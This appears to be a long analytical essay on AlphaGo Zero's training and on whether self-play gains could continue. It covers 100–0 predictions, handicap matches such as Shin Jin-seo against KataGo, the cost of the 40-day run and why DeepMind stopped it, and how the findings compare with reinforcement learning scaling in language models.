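The 100–0 results would have to stop earlier. With a komi of 7.5 there are no draws in Go, so one colour wins under perfect play. In a 100-game match each side normally takes that colour 50 times, and a perfect player would win all 50 of those games against anyone. To lose 0–100, a program has to lose all 50 games that it starts from a theoretically winning position. In the thread where Spight was writing, a user called jann pointed out that strong programs still make such mistakes, because otherwise White would win every game they play against themselves.

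In chess, most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, a perfect player never loses at all.

Program A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, so a fair test of Silver's prediction would also need matches against much older programs and unrelated ones.

### What each step would take

A program that wins each game with probability p wins 100 in a row with probability p^100. If p is below 97.05%, that happens less than 5% of the time. A 100–0 score therefore implies, with 95% confidence, a win rate above about 97%, or a lead of more than about 607 Elo points.

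That is the smallest lead that fits the score comfortably. To have an even chance of winning all 100 games, a program needs a win rate of 99.3%, or a lead of 863 points. For a 95% chance, it needs a lead of about 1,316 points. Silver predicted that score every time, so these larger leads are closer to what his prediction requires.

The next table converts the first two leads into compute, using rates of improvement measured in earlier training runs.

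| Source of the rate | Elo gain from ten times the compute | Compute for a 607-point lead | Compute for an 863-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, days 21 to 40 | 1,170 | 3.3 times | 5.5 times |
| KataGo's 19-day run | 575 | 11 times | 32 times |
| Hex | 500 | 16 times | 53 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 570 times | 8,400 times |

The first row is the least reliable because it comes from one stretch of one run. At the Hex rate, a 607-point step every two years would require compute to grow about fourfold each year. Over forty years, those twenty steps would multiply compute by about 10^24.

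If compute only doubled every two years, a new program would beat one from two years earlier by about 70–30 at the Hex rate. The forum user sorin, who started the thread Spight replied to, expected results more like 80–20. At the Hex rate, that would require each program to use about three times as much compute as the one before.

A developer could also spend the extra compute on search. ELF OpenGo gained about 200 points for each doubling of its simulations, so at that rate eight times as many would be enough for a 607-point lead. A single 100–0 result is therefore quite easy to arrange, but a long series of them is much harder, because each system has to beat a predecessor that already uses the larger search.

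DeepMind published one 100–0 result between generations of AlphaGo, when AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee. But AlphaGo Zero had a new network design and a new training method, whereas Silver's prediction is about running the same algorithm with more compute.

### Draws in chess

To beat AlphaZero 100–0 at chess, a successor would also have to win 100 games without a draw. In AlphaZero's 1,000-game match against Stockfish, 84% of the games were draws, and AlphaZero lost only six.

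The draws also limit how far ahead any future program could get. Suppose that perfect play is a draw, and that an engine loses a fraction L of its games to a perfect opponent and draws the rest. The perfect opponent's score is then:

L + (1 − L)/2 = (1 + L)/2

An engine that loses 10% of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest is only 35 Elo points below perfect play. One that loses half is 191 points below, and one that is 607 points below would lose 94%.

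Stockfish lost 15.5% of its games to AlphaZero. If a perfect opponent won no more often than that, this version of Stockfish was only 54 Elo points below perfect play. The true gap is probably larger, because a perfect opponent would punish mistakes that AlphaZero missed. Even so, Stockfish would have to lose six times as often for a 100–0 score to be likely.

Today's engines are stronger still. Top engines draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers often choose unbalanced openings. This produces more wins, but it wouldn't make the prediction correct. When two engines play each opening from both sides, each tends to win with the favoured side, which moves the overall score towards 50–50.

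A weaker version of Silver's prediction could hold in chess, with each new system winning some games against an older one and losing none. AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish ended that way. But as the older engines get better at holding draws, even those wins should become rare.

### Handicap gaps between programs

Draws don't compress differences in strength in Go as they do in chess, and handicap stones offer another way to measure the gap between two players. People were once much stronger than programs. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in about 2000 an expert in computer Go gave the strongest program a 29-stone handicap and still won.

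In May 2017 Silver described the gaps between DeepMind's own programs at a conference in Wuzhen, China. Okun, reporting from there, gives these figures:

| Stronger program | Weaker program | Stones the stronger program could give |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone | 4 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 3 |

Professionals at the event suggested a reason for Silver's caution about applying such handicaps to people: AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may give its opponent many chances to catch up. AlphaGo Master had just let Ke Jie finish within half a point.

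Adding up the handicap stones between versions would make AlphaGo Master six stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, which lost two of its ten games to Fan Hui, a professional. Master could then have given Fan Hui at least five or six stones, which is implausible against a human professional.

The value of a stone in Elo points also changes with strength. The rating gap is about 200 points per stone between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, and about 370 between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. In the thread with Spight, the user Uberdude argued that stronger players are more consistent, so a smaller difference in points on the board produces the same win rate. Another user noted that statistics from the European Go Database support this for human players. DeepMind's figures fit the pattern, but two gaps rounded to whole stones aren't enough to establish it.

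### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. The match allows a direct comparison between a top program and the best human player.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz that this handicap amounts to about one and a half extra moves, worth 18 or 18.5 points at the start of a game. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put Shin's starting lead at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. The 99% estimate is valid only if both sides play equally well from then on.

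The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours a game while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. 羊城晚报 reports that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports the first result. KataGo opened that game with a strange approach to a corner on move 3. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would play moves meant to exploit him and became too defensive. He then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre, which he lost.

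In the second game, Shin settled much of the board in the opening with a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorised with the help of AI analysis. Morse explained to Lantz that KataGo has no information about what a human may have studied, so its search treated the sequence as a difficult fight that Shin might get wrong. Shin played it correctly and kept his lead. He told reporters afterwards that for a while in the middle of the game he thought he was going to lose. His win made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

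KataGo changed its opening for the third game, but Shin answered calmly and the two sides competed mainly for territory. 信報財經新聞 reports that there was no major fight in the middle game.

Shin's final margins give a rough measure of how much better KataGo played. Starting from an 18.5-point lead, he lost 14 points in the second game and seven in the third. Morse noted that losing only seven points would have meant a close game if Shin had played first with no komi and no extra stones, but he didn't believe Shin was that close to KataGo.

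The margins could understate or overstate Shin's strength. A player who is ahead often gives up a few points to make the position safer, which would make Shin look weaker than he is. But Morse told Lantz that some of KataGo's handicap features had been turned down, which could make him look stronger. In its handicap mode, KataGo plays more aggressive moves that a weaker opponent may not know how to answer. It uses what it learned from games in which one side ran more simulations than the other. KataGo's odd third move in the first game initially made Morse think this mode was on.

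Professionals usually do much worse with two stones. Morse said that Tencent's program FineArt wins about 90% of its online games when it gives professionals this handicap, and slightly less against the very best. Those games are casual, with a minute per move. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, his chance of winning at least two of three would have been only 2.8%. His own strength, the long time limits and KataGo's settings probably all raised his chance in each game above 10%.

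With five hours to think, the best human may be about two stones weaker than KataGo. Three games are too few to rule out a gap of one stone or three, but the organisers plan to hold the match every year, so there may soon be better evidence. Some coverage made the gap look smaller. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the two stones.

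### The distance to perfect play in Go

Before AlphaGo, people commonly said that a top professional would need a three-stone handicap to play against God. In 2020 Spight recalled that players used to think people were at most four stones from perfect play, and estimated that the best programs were already about three stones stronger than people. Those figures would put the programs at most about one stone from perfect play. If KataGo is two stones stronger than Shin, the old estimates put it one or two stones from perfect play. But people made those estimates before they had seen play much better than their own.

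Spight suspected that programs were more than 20 points from perfect play. If they were closer, he argued, the gains from more search should already be shrinking, and ELF OpenGo's were not. However, steady gains can continue almost up to perfect play, as gains from training did in Connect Four and Pentago.

Strong Go programs still make mistakes. Spight listed ladders, counting, and judging which groups live or die as known weak points. Morse thought Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo during their match, but that KataGo was ahead because it judged the resulting positions far more accurately.

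Perfect play also doesn't determine how many stones a perfect player could give. After a large enough handicap, every move loses in theory, so a player considering only the theoretical result has no reason to prefer one over another. To win, it has to choose moves that its particular opponent will answer badly. Lantz makes a similar distinction in poker, where perfect play can't be exploited but wins less from a weak opponent than play that exploits that opponent's mistakes. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo after giving it nine stones because he knew how to trap its encircled groups. Against an opponent who knows all its weaknesses, a program could need many more handicap stones to be safe than the traditional estimates suggest.

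For ordinary play, a user called moha in the thread with Spight tried to count how many 100–0 steps might remain. He replaced 100–0 with 99–1, which corresponds to a definite win rate, and proceeded as follows:

1. Divide playing strength into classes, with each class winning 75% of its games against the one below.
2. Assume that moving up a class takes an improvement of at least half a point per game. A stone is worth about 14 points, so the last stone before perfect play contains at most 28 classes, and earlier stones contain fewer.
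3. Guess that perfect play is two or three stones above FineArt. That leaves perhaps 50 to 60 classes.
4. Divide by the 3.5 classes needed for a 99–1 score. The result is about 15 steps.

With the Elo formula, a 99–1 score takes 4.2 classes instead of 3.5, which reduces the total to between 12 and 14. The total depends much more on the guess about FineArt than on the choice of formula. If only one stone remained, there would be at most seven or eight steps.

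Uberdude gave a different example, in which successive 100–0 victories correspond to improvements of 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, they could continue for a long time and still add up to a small total. But the user jlt objected that the improvements can't keep shrinking, because Go scores are whole numbers before komi. A program whose only remaining fault is a one-point mistake in every tenth game will not lose 100 games in a row.

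If moha's 15 steps are about right and one came every two years, Silver's prediction could hold in Go for 30 years. But at the Hex rate and 607 points per step, the last system would need about 10^18 times as much compute as the first. On those assumptions, the necessary compute would become unaffordable while systems still had much room to improve at Go.

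## Why DeepMind stopped training

DeepMind never published an account of why the 40-day run ended. The public record consists of a May 2017 retirement announcement, which was about matches and didn't mention AlphaGo Zero, and a few informal remarks by David Silver and Demis Hassabis that autumn.

### What DeepMind said in 2017

On 27 May 2017, after AlphaGo Master had beaten Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the event would be AlphaGo's last. They called the week's games "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". The research team would turn to general algorithms that might one day help scientists cure diseases, save energy or invent new materials. DeepMind still planned a final paper, a teaching tool for Go players and the release of 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Fortune (2017) wrote that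 AlphaGo had "little left to prove".

The announcement ended AlphaGo's matches, but not necessarily its training. Outsiders learned about AlphaGo Zero only in October, when the paper came out. In an online question session that month, a reader asked whether AlphaGo Zero was still training, and Silver replied that AlphaGo had retired and that "the people and hardware resources have moved onto other projects".

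Another reader asked why DeepMind had stopped at 40 days when the program was "still climbing the performance ladder", and what would have happened after three months of training. Silver guessed that it was "a question of people and resources and priorities", and joked that after three months the reader might still be wondering about six. He didn't dispute that the program was still climbing, and his joke implies that DeepMind was not holding back a longer run. But he was answering casually, and he didn't say how much each of the three reasons mattered.

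Several related questions got no answer. The user okimoyo asked whether the published curve ended at about 40 days because of a publication deadline or because AlphaGo Zero had stopped improving significantly. Others asked how DeepMind had settled on 40 days and whether training had hit a ceiling. The lack of answers is weak evidence about why training stopped, because the session drew 488 comments and many other questions also went unanswered.

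Hassabis gave similar reasons. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reports him saying at the October press briefing that several researchers had already left AlphaGo to apply similar techniques to practical problems, and that protein folding was a promising one. Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017) quotes him as saying that AlphaGo "wasn't just about winning the game of Go" but was also a step towards general-purpose learning algorithms. The remark about needing the computers "for something else" followed in November.

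These statements agree with one another, though they all come from sources with an interest in presenting the end of the run as a choice. The mention of people matters because a longer run would presumably have taken up engineers' time as well as the chips. Silver declined readers' requests for AlphaGo's code because it was "a prohibitively intricate codebase", and engineers presumably had to look after a system like that while it trained.

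### What the 40-day run cost

DeepMind didn't publish the cost either, but outsiders have estimated it from the number of games:

cost = games × moves per game × seconds per move × chips per game ÷ 3,600 × price per chip-hour

The most detailed estimate, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), uses these inputs for the 40-day run:

- **Games:** 29 million, from the AlphaGo Zero paper.
- **Moves per game:** 211, an assumed average.
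- **Seconds per move:** 0.8. The paper gives about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 simulations, and the estimate doubles this because the 40-block network has twice as many layers.
- **Chips per game:** four TPUs.
- **Price:** $6.50 per TPU-hour, Google's rental price in March 2018.

The result is 5.4 million TPU-hours, or $35.4 million, equivalent to about 5,700 TPUs running continuously for 40 days. The same method gives $3.0 million for the 3-day run.

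The least certain input is the assumption that each self-play game used four TPUs. The finished program used four in its matches, but Silver and colleagues don't specify the number for self-play. With one TPU per game, the estimate falls to $8.8 million. A machine could also have played several games at once, in which case the time per move would overstate the compute each game needed.

AlphaZero offers a check, because DeepMind did disclose its self-play hardware. In Go, 5,000 TPUs played 21 million games in 34 hours, which is 170,000 TPU-hours. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games with twice as many simulations per move. If AlphaZero's network had 20 blocks, each of AlphaGo Zero's simulations also took about twice as much compute:

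170,000 × (29/21) × 2 × 2 ≈ 940,000 TPU-hours

At $6.50 an hour, that comes to $6.1 million, about a sixth of the published estimate. This method doesn't require knowing the number of moves per game, as long as it was similar for both programs. It also assumes that DeepMind's self-play software was equally efficient in both projects, but DeepMind may have improved it in between.

The price is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that technology companies' internal costs are very different from what customers pay, and gives Google's TPUs as an example. The hourly cost to Google may be lower than the rental price, but Google also paid to develop the chips. The table shows the rental price next to an illustrative internal cost of $2.

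| Assumption about self-play | TPU-hours | Cost at $6.50 | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four TPUs per game, 0.8 seconds a move | 5.4 million | $35.4 million | $10.9 million |
| Four TPUs per game, 0.4 seconds a move | 2.7 million | $17.7 million | $5.4 million |
| One TPU per game, 0.8 seconds a move | 1.4 million | $8.8 million | $2.7 million |
| As efficient as AlphaZero | 0.9 million | $6.1 million | $1.9 million |

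Hassabis mentioned a different figure at the October briefing. Nature reports an estimate of $25 million for the hardware but says this was for four TPUs, which would make each chip worth more than $6 million. A member of a computer Go mailing list pointed to a claim that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on thousands of TPUs. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who was about to start Leela Zero, wrote on the list in *Zero performance* (2017) that he thought this would explain the $25 million. That amount is about $4,400 a chip for 5,700 TPUs.

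However, the $25 million purchase price covers hardware that can be used for more than one run. If the hardware lasts three years, 40 days of use costs about $0.9 million, plus electricity and staff.

The estimate of 1,700 years on ordinary hardware comes from the same discussion. Pascutto based it on a consumer graphics card that needed 9.3 seconds to evaluate the 1,600 positions for one move. Finishing in 40 days would have taken about 15,600 such cards.

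All these figures are incomplete. DeepMind also played 1.24 million test games between versions, which added about 4% to the self-play, and used another 64 GPUs to update the network, a small expense by comparison. Nobody outside the company can estimate the cost of the preliminary runs or the salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, while energy made up only 2–6%, so DeepMind's staff costs may have been substantial too.

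A University of Alberta course page titled *what we don't know* lists the number and type of machines that trained AlphaGo Zero among the open questions. DeepMind has also not disclosed what, if anything, it paid Google for them. An outsider renting TPUs in 2018 might have paid from $6 million to $35 million, while the cost to Google could have been as low as $1 million or $2 million.

### The case for stopping

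The economic argument runs as follows:

1. AlphaGo Zero's rating was still rising on day 40.
2. Each further gain took more compute than the last.
3. The program was already stronger than any human.
4. The same chips and people could do more valuable work elsewhere.

Therefore DeepMind had good reason to stop, even if the program could still have improved.

The next table shows how the cost of each gain rises by dividing the cost of each period by the Elo points gained. It assumes a cost of $35.4 million for the whole run, or about $0.88 million a day. The rows after day 40 use the two curves that fit the published landmarks equally well.

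| Period | Elo gained | Cost per Elo point |
|---|---|---|
| Days 3 to 21 | 1,119 | $14,000 |
| Days 21 to 40 | 327 | $51,000 |
| Days 40 to 80, steady gain per doubling | 352 | $100,000 |
| Days 40 to 80, levelling off | 110 | $320,000 |
| Days 80 to 160, steady gain per doubling | 352 | $200,000 |
| Days 80 to 160, levelling off | 7 | $10 million |

A lower estimate of the run's cost would reduce every cost in the same proportion. On either curve, the next 40 days would have produced much less improvement per dollar than the first 40.

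A stronger program would also have added little to the research. Silver and colleagues describe their main contribution as showing that a program can reach superhuman level "without human domain knowledge". AlphaGo Zero had already provided strong evidence for that on day 21, when it passed AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games. According to the paper, DeepMind could also have spread the search over many machines but preferred to keep it simple. A team that wanted the highest possible rating would probably have used the extra machines.

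It is harder to judge from outside whether the chips had better uses. One possible use was AlphaZero, whose chess, shogi and Go programs took 55 hours to train in total, or 275,000 TPU-hours of self-play. On the estimates above, another 40 days of AlphaGo Zero would have used 3 to 20 times as many TPU-hours. No public statement confirms that AlphaZero took over AlphaGo Zero's chips, but the comparison gives a rough idea of what else DeepMind could have done with them.

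The chips may also have become more valuable to Google over time. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the host Stephanie Zhan recalled Ioannis Antonoglou telling her that the AlphaGo project existed partly because Google needed a test customer for its TPUs. If few other teams wanted the chips at first, AlphaGo would have taken little compute away from other projects early on, and more as those projects found uses for the chips.

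### A plateau, a full network or a deadline

AlphaGo Zero's training curve jumps near days 33 and 36, and Hassabis said that DeepMind never found the limit. Both count against a technical reason for stopping, namely that the program had reached a plateau by day 40. A slowdown is much harder to rule out as a motive. Daily gains had fallen by nearly three quarters since the first three weeks, and anyone allocating the machines could have seen that on the graph.

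The 40-block network might also have been running out of capacity. Leela Zero eventually stalled with a network of that size, although KataGo's better results with 20 blocks suggest that size wasn't the main problem. If DeepMind had suspected a capacity limit, training a larger network from scratch would have made more sense than continuing the same run. An 80-block network would have roughly doubled the compute per game again. Silver and Schrittwieser have not mentioned capacity as a reason for stopping.

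One date from the question session bears on whether a deadline ended the training. When Thomas Anthony mentioned the Expert Iteration paper, Silver replied that it probably hadn't been published when DeepMind submitted its own paper, on 7 April 2017. If that submission included the 40-day run, training must have started by 26 February and finished at least seven weeks before the retirement announcement. In that case, the retirement would not have ended the run, though the same priorities could explain both decisions.

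DeepMind could instead have added the run while the paper was under review, since the journal didn't publish it until October. Either way, journals usually accept submissions all year, so DeepMind would mostly have chosen its own submission date. The team also had to prepare for its May match with Ke Jie. Wanting to finish a paper or prepare for a match would fit Silver's answer about people and priorities, but it would mean that DeepMind stopped at 40 days because of its schedule, not because it had weighed the value of further gains against the resources they would take.

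Inverse argued at the time that a professional circuit dominated by AI would be no fun and might put young people off Go. It also said that DeepMind's engineers were among the best in the world, so a board game was unlikely to keep them interested for long. Concern for human players could explain why DeepMind ended AlphaGo's matches, but DeepMind could have kept training it in private.

### The objection that Go was still useful

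Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go software SmartGo, disagreed with AlphaGo's retirement on the day DeepMind announced it. DeepMind's stated reason was that the Wuzhen games were the highest possible pinnacle, which Kierulf (2017) called "rubbish" in *Highest Possible Pinnacle?*. He argued that AlphaGo could still have tried to repeat its 60 straight wins without komi, or to win a match while giving handicap stones.

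Kierulf argued mainly that Go is useful for research. It has measurable results and can generate its own test data, so researchers can quickly tell whether a change to a learning algorithm works. Testing the same change in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would be much harder. DeepMind had said that the 2017 version needed a tenth of the computing power of the 2016 version, and Kierulf asked whether the team could reduce it by another factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand.

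Later work supports this. KataGo reached ELF OpenGo's strength with about a fiftieth of the compute, so large efficiency gains were still possible, and much of the work that found them happened outside DeepMind. DeepMind continued some work on Go. Silver said in the question session that active research into making AlphaGo stronger had stopped, but that DeepMind's researchers could still use it as a testbed for new ideas. DeepMind also trained AlphaZero and MuZero to play Go.

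But Kierulf was asking for better algorithms and new challenges, not more days of the same training. Someone who accepted his objection in full could still have stopped the 40-day run and used the machines for shorter experiments. The objection counts against the claim that nothing valuable remained to be done in Go, but the economic argument doesn't need a claim that strong.

### How technical facts shape the economic choice

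People who cite AlphaGo Zero often contrast economic reasons for stopping with technical ones, but the shape of the training curve belongs to both. Suppose that a program gains b points each time its total training time doubles. On day t it is then gaining

b / (t × ln 2)

points per day, where ln 2 is about 0.693. With b = 352, that is about 13 points on day 40. Now suppose that each point is worth v dollars to the developer and that a day of training costs c dollars. Training is worth its cost until the two sides are equal:

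v × b / (t × ln 2) = c, so t = v × b / (c × ln 2)

This gives a definite day to stop for any cost above zero, even though the curve never levels off. A developer who paid $0.88 million a day and valued an Elo point at about $70,000 would be right to stop on day 40. If compute cost half as much, the same developer would train for 80 days but gain only another 352 points.

AlphaGo Zero's returns from training diminished, which makes stopping sensible even when nothing else changes. If it had instead gained 17 points every day, and a point had always been worth the same, then training that was worth paying for on day 39 would have been worth paying for on every later day. DeepMind would have needed an outside reason to stop, such as a more urgent project.

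The formula treats every point as equally valuable. Further points were probably worth less to DeepMind once the program had beaten AlphaGo Master, so the best day to stop would have been earlier than the formula gives. Volunteer projects such as Leela Zero and KataGo pay very little for compute, so they could keep training for years after a company with other uses for its chips would have stopped.

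A developer who stops training because further gains are too expensive doesn't find out whether the program could have kept improving with more compute or had reached its limit.

### How people retell the case now

Some members of the AlphaGo team have returned to the subject in recent years, usually to draw lessons for newer AI systems. Antonoglou, who later co-founded Reflection AI, makes the strongest claim about compute. Describing what happened when the team added compute, made the networks bigger and used more games, Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital, "You always get a better player." Antonoglou called this deterministic and said that a well-defined reinforcement learning problem lets developers "exchange compute for intelligence".

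That is close to the idea that AlphaGo Zero would have kept improving, but it refers to larger networks combined with more training, not to extending the 40-day run. "Always" is also too strong for self-play programs in general. ELF OpenGo barely improved when Facebook extended its training, and the largest Oware networks played worse than smaller ones. Earlier in the same interview, Antonoglou said AlphaZero repeats its cycle of search and training "until it converges", which suggests that a given run eventually stops improving.

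Silver now uses the programs mainly to argue that AI should learn from experience instead of human data. Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), a podcast episode with Silver, contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero with language models, which depend on what people have written. According to the episode's description, both programs surpassed humans without prior human knowledge, but this isn't true of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. For his talk *The Era of Experience* that November, Silver (2025) chose AlphaZero as an example, alongside a system that won a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad and one that discovered new learning algorithms. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start a company called Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in January 2026 in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*.

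Schrittwieser, now at Anthropic, also argues that people underestimate how fast AI is improving, but he bases this on a different trend. The MAD Podcast's *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* (2025) summarises his argument that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every three or four months. The episode also discusses scaling reinforcement learning, and uses AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of the kind of new idea future systems might have.

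Eric Jang, who was never on the AlphaGo team, emphasises that the same strength can be reached with less compute, whereas Antonoglou's account is about gaining strength by using more. Jang told Dwarkesh that KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40.

These later accounts add little on why training stopped, so the claim that it stopped for economic reasons still rests on what Silver and Hassabis said in 2017. At the time, the team drew a different lesson about compute from the one people now draw. Nature quotes Silver as saying at the October briefing that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". In the question session that month, Schrittwieser also called the algorithm more important than the data, because AlphaGo Zero had trained so much more efficiently than the AlphaGo of the previous paper.

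## Whether the result carries over to language models

People often cite AlphaGo in arguments about language models. Developers first train these models to predict human text (pretraining). Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether it solved them. People who believe AlphaGo Zero could have improved for as long as it had compute may expect the same of a language model that learns from its own attempts.

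That expectation depends on how similar language model training is to AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero's self-play training relied on an exact simulator, a clear result for every game, an opponent that improved along with the learner, and a search that reliably chose better moves than the network alone. Language models have some of these for some tasks.

| | Go | Proofs that a computer can check | Maths answers and code | Essays, advice and most other work |
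|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | The rules | The proof checker | For running code, but not for steps of reasoning | Rarely |
| Certain result | The final score | The checker accepts only valid proofs | Mostly, though a right answer can follow from bad reasoning and tests can miss bugs | No, only someone's judgment |
| Opponent that improves | A copy of the program | None, so training needs many new problems | None, unless the model also sets the problems | Rarely |
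| Search that beats the raw network | Yes | Yes | Partly, through longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Hard to tell without a certain result |

Mathematics and code come closest to Go, and most of the measurements come from there.

### One mark for a whole answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a typical training step, it attempts the same problem several times, each time writing out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program marks the answers. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets four right, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average reward is −0.5, so the right attempts are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Training makes every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are right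 or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Training a language model by reinforcement learning is closer to the self-play stage of the 2016 AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero when one result applies to the whole attempt. A useless step in a successful attempt then gets the same reward as the step that solved the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) allowed up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt, about 60 times the number of moves in a Go game.

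Jang told Dwarkesh that Go has the same difficulty, since no single move earns its own reward. AlphaGo Zero got around this because its search suggested a better move in every position.

Tree search is hard to transfer to text. AlphaGo Zero's network chose among 362 moves, so 1,600 simulations could examine all the plausible ones. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and most of those choices make little difference to whether an argument works. Searching over whole steps of reasoning would avoid that problem, but nobody can list all the possible steps, and the search would need a reliable estimate of whether a half-finished argument will succeed. Khatri and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers published the first comprehensive account of this kind of training, learned without tree search.

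A language model can still do something like a search by writing out several possibilities before it answers. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with small language models trained on records of human chess games. They taught the models to write out possible continuations, entirely in chess moves, before choosing one, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The models began to consider more alternatives and propose better moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

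### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured how far reinforcement learning takes a language model as compute increases. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, including 100,000 on one run. In that run, a model with 8 billion parameters practised repeatedly on a fixed collection of about 53,000 maths problems. Every 100 training steps, it made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that the researchers had kept out of training. The share of correct attempts, called the pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

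R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 64.5%, with B = 1.7. The rest of the run followed the prediction, levelling off near 65%. With that value of B, a model has made 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid, so another tenfold increase in compute can add at most the remaining 2%.

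The prediction depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to almost the same data predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law predicted 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%. AlphaGo Zero's published ratings do not settle which of these formulas to use.

This ceiling seems to contradict the board-game results, where each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of Elo points. Part of the contradiction comes from the choice of scale. If a program's Bradley–Terry strength grows as C^α, its win rate against an opponent that stays the same is

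win rate = 1 / (1 + (C₀/C)^α)

where C₀ is the compute at which the two are equally strong. That is Khatri's formula with R₀ = 0 and A = 1. A Connect Four program whose Elo rating rises in a straight line would therefore also produce an S-shaped curve if researchers plotted its wins instead.

To do the reverse for tests with percentage scores, Fogelson and colleagues take the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the share of errors. This measure rises by the same amount each time the share of errors falls to a tenth, so a model approaching 100% can keep improving on it steadily. But if a model levels off at 64.5%, its share of errors never falls below 35.5%, and its curve flattens on this scale too. So an S-shaped curve is evidence that language models run out of improvement sooner than Go programs only if it levels off well below 100%.

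The ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. Early in the study, a more precise calculation in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, and a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the compute. Connect Four networks of a fixed size also levelled off, with larger ones reaching a higher rating. The steady gains in board games came from comparing the best networks of many sizes, so a single language model's curve should be compared with that of a single board-game network, which levels off.

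The fixed problem set could also contribute to the ceiling. AlphaGo Zero always played an equal opponent, so its games stayed about as hard to win. A language model practising on the same problems eventually solves some every time and others never, and it learns nothing from either. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling rose when they permanently removed problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

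### Later measurements

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a logarithmic law that predicts a fixed gain for each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers trained two copies of an open 14-billion-parameter model, one on 48,000 maths problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. Both formulas fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths-only run stayed closer to the logarithmic line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

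They also proved that, in a simplified model of the training, both formulas closely approximate the same learning curve over a limited range. A good fit to part of a run therefore can't show whether a ceiling exists. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with their chess models. Most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so they relied on a logarithmic law and could estimate a ceiling only for the models with 20 million parameters.

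Both formulas were also less reliable outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues could predict results on maths tests fairly well, but the two runs' results on coding and planning tests often departed from the fitted curves.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found similar difficulties in two single-player video games, without any language model. Ratings rose by about 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, close to the rate for Connect Four. With a hundred times more compute than the largest runs used for the original fit, the programs in both games finished about 80 points below the prediction.

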